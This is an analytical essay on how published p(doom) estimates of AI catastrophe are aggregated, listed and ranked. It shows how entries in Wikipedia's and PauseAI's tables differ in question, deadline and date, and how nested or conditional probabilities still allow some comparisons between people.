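Shendruk doubts that even a careful average is worth having, because combining baseless numbers produces "a single baseless number". There is a mathematical reply to this. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that the mean never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. More exactly,

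score of the mean = average individual score − variance of the forecasts.

If the disaster didn't happen, the forecasts of the five people who gave between 0.1% and 95% would have an average squared error of 0.23, and their mean would have a squared error of 0.10. If it did happen, the figures would be 0.59 and 0.46. In both cases the mean is more accurate, on average, than one of the five picked at random, and this holds even if all five are pure guesses. But the mean may still be a bad forecast, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between people. If every forecast in a group is 20 points too high, so is their mean.

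Pooling has also worked on questions whose answers are now known. In Francis Galton's study of guesses at the weight of an ox, the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, although it didn't beat a simple extrapolation of trends. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally did better than the mean in forecasting tournaments.

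Pooling also improves AI forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a score of 0.1182 for a single AI forecast picked at random and 0.1140 for the mean of ten, where lower is better. The median scored almost the same, at 0.1138. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pairs of weaker AI models could match a stronger one. In 11 of 16 groups of models, the best pair did at least as well as the strongest single model. Adding more models didn't reliably improve the results.

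It's doubtful how far any of this applies to extinction. Peng and colleagues weighted each model by the accuracy of its earlier forecasts, which nobody can do for forecasts of extinction. The 2022 tournament doesn't help identify the best forecasters either, because accuracy on the short-term questions barely correlated with views on long-term risks. Pooling also can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes, and both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On three AI benchmarks and the mathematical olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

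A good record on ordinary questions can also hide large errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so the two nearly always agree. It would take about a trillion questions to tell with 95% confidence which is better using the Brier score, or about a hundred million using a score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A panel whose members all did this could therefore put a one-in-a-million risk at 1% and still have an excellent record.

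## Why ranking people by their figure misleads, and which comparisons survive

Ranking people by their figures is no safer than averaging the figures when people estimated different things, even though a ranking uses only the order. Gwen's 4% was for extinction by 2036, and Hugo's 60% was for permanent loss of control if somebody builds superintelligence. Ranking Hugo above Gwen doesn't show which of them is more worried about either outcome.

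Many of the figures that people compare come from a table on Wikipedia and from PauseAI's list. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, for example, refers readers to both. News reports also put figures side by side without giving the question behind each one, as Axios did when it gave the odds of AI catastrophe as "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher".

### Entries that don't match their sources

In December 2026, Wikipedia's table listed 39 people in alphabetical order. Nine entries had no date beside the figure, and only four included a time frame for the disaster.

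Holden Karnofsky's 10–90% is a range of views he considers reasonable, not his own estimate. It applies to what he calls a nearcast on his blog, Cold Takes, which is a scenario where transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. The range therefore leaves out futures in which such AI arrives much later or never.

Karnofsky's entry in Wikipedia's table used to be 50%. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* also gives him 50%, but "on a somewhat related question". *P(doom)*, a copy of Wikipedia's table from August 2025, lists the 50% without that qualification. Anyone who compared the old entry with the new one might think Karnofsky had become less certain, although neither figure was his overall probability of doom.

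The table lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, at 5–50% and dates the figure 23 May 2025. That is the day a Wikipedia editor retrieved the source, an interview from 2011. The interviewer asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which dates the interview correctly, quotes Legg's answer for the first year after something like human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

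Legg's range therefore has a condition and a very short deadline, which the table omits. In the same interview, he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, so his probability that it would arrive by then and wipe out humanity within a year was at most half his range, or 2.5–25%. It was lower still if he thought somebody might build it well. His answer would have been much higher over an unlimited period, because he thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part.

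Yoshua Bengio's entry fell from 50% in the August 2025 copy of the table to 20% in the December 2026 copy, although both cite the same July 2023 news article. Bengio told the reporter that his estimate for a catastrophic outcome was "around, like, 20 percent." One of his inputs was a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and the older copy listed this input as his p(doom). Elon Musk's entry also changed, from 10–30% to 10–20%, without a new source.

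Even correct figures go out of date. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, put his p(doom) above 80% in 2023 and said it had been about 20% two years earlier. A ranking made in 2021 would have placed him level with Bengio's later figure of 20%, but one made in 2023 would have placed him near Yudkowsky. Wikipedia's table has a footnote about the change but still lists his 2023 figure next to figures from autumn 2026. Since a person's estimate can change by 60 percentage points in two years, a three-year-old figure is weak evidence of what they think now.

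The dates are not always reliable. The table dates Hendrycks's figure to 7 December 2023 and Jan Leike's to 12 July 2023, but the August 2025 copy cites the same magazine article for both. Somebody probably read 12/07/2023 in the American order for one entry and in the European order for the other.

An entry can even reflect the person's values rather than their expectations. The August 2025 copy listed the computer scientist Richard Sutton at 0%, the same as the investor Marc Andreessen. According to a footnote, Sutton rejected the possibility of an existential catastrophe from AI because he doesn't consider human extinction necessarily bad. He could have thought extinction almost certain and still ranked last. His entry was no longer in the table in December 2026.

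### People, sharks and Russian roulette

PauseAI lists people from the highest figure to the lowest and ranks familiar dangers among them. In May 2026 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was first. Ten rounds of Russian roulette ranked between Yudkowsky and Hendrycks. This fits their figures, because the chance of dying is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84%, if the player spins the cylinder before each round. A gunshot wound to the chest and a year of weekly BASE jumps were further down.

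The figures for these dangers don't cover the same period as the people's estimates, or as one another. The last entry is the yearly risk of a shark attack, just below the estimate from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Wikipedia's table lists LeCun at less than 0.01%, with no period. If he meant the next hundred years, his figure comes to less than about one in a million per year, which might rank below the shark risk. But converting an undated figure to a yearly risk requires guessing the period. Globaia declines to convert a 10% estimate from AI researchers because the survey behind it set no date.

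In an older version of PauseAI's list, Christiano ranked below Amodei, Bengio and Musk, but by May 2026 he ranked above all three. Both rankings fit figures he gave in spring 2023, the lower one for a takeover that kills many or most humans and the higher one for doom in general. PauseAI had switched from the first question to the second.

Some of the older version's notes were also missing from the newer one. According to one, Vitalik Buterin's figure "specifically means AI takeover". According to another, Hinton's figure was the chance of extinction in the next 30 years if AI is unregulated. The newer note on Hinton includes an earlier 10% and a more recent remark that good outcomes for humanity are "Kinda 50-50". An outcome can fail to be good without anyone dying, so the two numbers don't show that Hinton's estimate of extinction rose fivefold.

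Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, is listed at 40% on his own list, with a note that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". Suppose he gives a successful pause a 50% chance, which would leave a 10% chance that things go well without one. His probability of doom if nobody pauses would then be 40% out of 50%, or 80%. He ranks below Christiano, but might rank near Hendrycks if everyone answered assuming that AI development continues.

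The French version explicitly presents the list as a ranking. Pause IA titles it *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, or "ranking of scientists by p(doom)", although the people on it include a blogger, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch and Meindertsma himself.

PauseAI warns readers that definitions differ and that estimates often lack a deadline. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* has a similar warning under a chart that places everybody on one scale from 0% to 100%. The warnings are correct, but a shared scale still encourages readers to compare the figures.

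### Vitalik Buterin and a commenter

The ranking can change even when two people state their questions clearly. Buterin gave 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. A LessWrong commenter compared these figures with their own.

| | Doom | Extinction by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Vitalik Buterin | 12% | at least 9% |
| Commenter | 60% | 10% |

On the first question, the commenter's probability is five times Buterin's, 60% against 12%. On the second, their probabilities are nearly equal, and Buterin's may be higher, because his "at least 9%" could mean 11%. A campaigner who wanted to know which of them fears more for the lives of people now living would therefore learn very little from the 60% and the 12%.

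Buterin and the commenter disagree mainly about what doom would look like. At most three of Buterin's 12 percentage points are for doom without extinction by 2050, compared with 50 of the commenter's 60. The commenter thought Buterin was overconfident that doom would mean early extinction, and guessed that on reflection Buterin would raise his p(doom) but leave his probability of extinction by 2050 roughly unchanged. He would then rank much higher by p(doom) without thinking extinction by 2050 much more likely.

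### Listed figures in an economic model

Researchers have started to build on the lists. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much humanity should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. Their model starts with transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. It has four probabilities:

- p₁ is the probability that such AI arrives within a chosen period.
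- p₂ is the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions.
- p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄ is the probability that an AI with good goals at first later goes wrong and can't correct itself.

Doom can come from bad goals at the start or from a later failure, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Growiec and Prettner then chose inputs that roughly reproduce figures on PauseAI's list. Four of their nine scenarios are:

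| Person or group | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Result | Listed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 50% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 10–25% |
| Superforecasters | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 0.38% |

Bengio's and Amodei's scenarios have almost the same overall probability of doom. But if transformative AI arrives, the probability is 37.5% in Bengio's scenario and 19.5% in Amodei's. Growiec and Prettner stress that scenarios with the same p(doom) are not equivalent, because they lead to different economic growth and human welfare.

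They say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked experts for these four probabilities. They call the values their own numerical illustrations and tell readers not to attribute them to the people named. They also decline to predict the true p(doom), so their main conclusion, that even a low risk justifies far more spending on safety, doesn't depend on the list.

These caveats cover the inputs but not the listed figures, which estimate different things from the model. Bengio's 20% includes the risk that people turn AI against humanity, while the model excludes deliberate misuse. The superforecasters' 0.38% is for extinction by 2100, while the model also counts permanent disempowerment as doom. Hinton's 50% is close to his estimate before considering other people's views, and his estimate after considering them is much lower. Growiec and Prettner also cite Legg's 5–50% in a footnote to recent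 estimates by the heads of AI companies, without mentioning that it dates from 2011.

### Figures that set limits

Some comparisons are still possible, because one event can contain another. If A can't happen without B also happening, then a consistent person must have

P(A) ≤ P(B).

A person's figure for a narrow outcome or an early deadline is a lower limit on their figure for a broader outcome or a later deadline.

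| Published figure | What follows for the same person |
|---|---|
| Hubinger: more than 10% for extinction by 2036 | more than 10% for extinction by 2100 |
| 15: less than 1% for extinction by 2100 | less than 1% for extinction by 2036, but no limit on AI takeover |
| Ord: 10% for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | at most 10% for the same catastrophe by 2070, and at most 10% for extinction from unaligned AI by 2120 |

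The rule holds only if the cause and conditions stay the same. It also can't determine which probability should be higher when one event is narrower but has a later deadline. For example, a person could consistently give extinction by 2100 either a higher or a lower probability than an AI takeover by 2040.

The same reasoning can show which of two people is more pessimistic. Suppose the first gives probability x to a narrow event and the second gives probability y to a broader event that contains it. If x is larger than y, the first person must think both events are more likely than the second person does. If x is smaller than y, either person could be more pessimistic about either event.

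AI Impacts keeps a list of estimates that states the event and date for each, which makes them easier to compare. It gives similar figures for Carlsmith and Ord, at more than 10% and 10%. Carlsmith's figure is for an existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced AI systems that plan and seek power against their makers' intentions, while Ord's covers unaligned AI in general and runs to 2120. Carlsmith gave a higher probability to a narrower event with an earlier deadline, so he was more pessimistic than Ord about both events. Ord's estimate dates from 2020 and Carlsmith's from 2022, so the difference could partly reflect what happened in between.

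Hubinger and Amodei, who work at the same company, can't be ranked by their figures. A ranking would put Amodei's 25% above Hubinger's "more than 10%", but Amodei's figure is for things going "really, really badly", and Hubinger's is for the narrower outcome of extinction. If Amodei's 25% includes extinction and covers the same decade as Hubinger's figure, his probability of extinction could be anything from 0% to 25%, which might be above or below Hubinger's. Hubinger's probability of the broader outcome could be anything above 10%. Amodei gave no deadline, which makes the comparison even less certain.

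Conditional figures can also set limits. If doom is possible only after somebody builds superintelligence, then over the same period

P(D) = P(S) × P(D | S) ≤ P(D | S).

If Irving meant his 50% as conditional, his overall figure can't be above 50%, and someone who gave an unconditional 60% for the same outcome and period would be more pessimistic. AI Impacts also lists a conditional figure for Ord, a 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control of its future if something more intelligent than us appears this century. His unconditional 10% is lower, as it should be, and would fit roughly even odds of that condition being met.

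A figure conditional on superintelligence may not be an upper limit on the overall figure if weaker AI can also cause doom. Somebody who expects a superintelligence to keep the peace but thinks weaker AI could cause a terrible war might put doom at 5% with superintelligence and 15% without it. If they considered both futures equally likely, their overall figure would be 10%, twice the conditional one. Similarly, a figure that assumes nobody intervenes is an upper limit only if intervention wouldn't make things worse, for example by driving the most dangerous projects into secrecy.

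Changes in one person's figure are often easier to interpret than differences between people, because the same person is more likely to mean the same thing each time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, raised his figure from 60% in 2023 to 70% in 2025, and Hendrycks compared his own two figures in a single statement. But one person's definition can also change. Buterin gave about 10% in 2023 and 12% in 2025, and if only the first was specifically for AI takeover, the rise may come from a broader definition.

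### Several numbers instead of one

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* lists many people's figures, but in a footnote it objects to giving only one per person and recommends several, each assuming a different response by society. Suppose Karin and Leo both put the probability of doom at 80%. Karin thinks nothing people do will change it. Leo thinks the risk is 90% if governments do nothing and 10% if they agree to stop, but he gives an agreement only a one in eight chance. Their overall figures are identical, but only Leo has reason to campaign for an agreement. If everyone mistook Leo's view for Karin's, people might give up on preventing a disaster that they could have avoided.

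Some people would rather discuss policies than probabilities. In the discussion under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, one reader recalled an argument about free speech that went nowhere, but the two sides quickly agreed once the reader suggested specific rules for social media. Another reader worried that asking for policies would draw attention to the most dramatic ones.

A writer on LessWrong suggests comparing the evidence that changed people's minds. A pessimist might start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of extinction, then learn of a promising safety technique and move to 9 to 1. Their p(doom) is still 90%, so they would rank near the top of any list, even though the good news cut their odds by a factor of 11.

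Forecasters make their questions comparable with resolution criteria, written conditions that settle whether an event has happened. Alexander uses something similar for the speed of AI progress in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. His "superhuman gap" starts when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and ends when AI clearly surpasses the most brilliant people in nine out of ten fields. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under one year, 50% that it is under four and 75% that it is under ten. Anyone who answers the same question can see whether they disagree with him about a very short gap, a very long one or both. They would still need to agree on who decides when AI has clearly surpassed those people.

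### Probability maps

A probability map breaks a forecast into linked boxes, or nodes, each with its own probability. *It's dangerous to calculate p(doom) alone, take this* introduces a calculator in which users set the starting probabilities with sliders and the program calculates the rest. Two people can compare their maps to find where they disagree.

One participant in an online discussion of such maps proposed giving each competing definition its own node and letting each person link the ones they consider important to a central node for p(doom). Alice could link permanent loss of control to her p(doom) node, and Bob could leave it out of his. Their totals would still differ, but they would see that they gave loss of control almost the same probability.

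*We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) describes a shared map that a team built at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. Users choose labels for the danger, the time frame and whether the numbers reflect only their own model or also allow for outside considerations. The labels change only the text, so somebody who switches from thirty years to ten has to lower the probabilities by hand. Two people need matching labels before they compare maps.

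The site can then measure how much each disagreement matters. In Herrington's example, one user gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe in worlds where the danger comes from many AI systems, and another gives 15%. If the first user accepted the second's 15%, their total would rise by only 2.2 percentage points, because they give such worlds a 44% probability. Agreeing on one node can also widen the gap between two totals, if the user with the higher total gave the lower risk on that node.

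Nobody can build a map without judging which questions matter. Herrington's team wanted a structure that people with any worldview could accept, but several readers thought some nodes, such as whether an AI system understands the danger it is causing, had little to do with the risk. One reader wanted questions about the speed of AI progress, alignment techniques and government action, but conceded that too many questions would make the map unwieldy. *Are we locked into p(doom)*, by a member of the same project, describes another version with a dozen nodes under the capacity of AI models and only two under the external environment, one of them human policy.

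The site also has ready-made maps for prominent people. An AI system estimated the probabilities in these maps from public statements, and Herrington warns that the people haven't endorsed the estimates. In a list, these numbers would be even less reliable than the entries for Karnofsky and Legg.

### The cost of a longer question

Few people will answer a long question, and fewer will repeat the full answer. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, received 21 answers to its question about what counts as doom but at most seven to the one about the probability of disempowerment, even though its readers were unusually interested in the subject.

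Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, asks guests for a single p(doom) and defends the practice. He accepts that the difference between 30% and 70% may not be worth a debate. But more than a third of his guests give figures outside 10–90%, and he finds that these figures often explain their views on policy. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark gave more than 90% and his opponent, Dean Ball, gave less than 0.1%. Shapira thought their disagreement about policy became much clearer once they had given these figures. His defence is strongest when two people answer the same question in the same conversation and can ask each other what they mean. It doesn't do much to justify comparing figures collected from interviews years apart.

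Mowshowitz has defended the term on different grounds, arguing that it is catchy enough to make people think about a risk they would otherwise ignore. Critics of the term on LessWrong answer that "40%" sounds precise and hides a misunderstanding that would be easier to notice with an openly vague sentence such as "I'm worried about AI".

A useful statement can be short, though. On 9 September 2026, the software engineer known as 15 posted a p(doom) of "<1%" on X. The next day he defined it as the probability that "humans are extinct by 2100 due to AI", allowing for human intervention. That one sentence includes the outcome, the deadline, the cause and the assumption about intervention. Wikipedia's table lists only "<1%" and puts the rest in a footnote.
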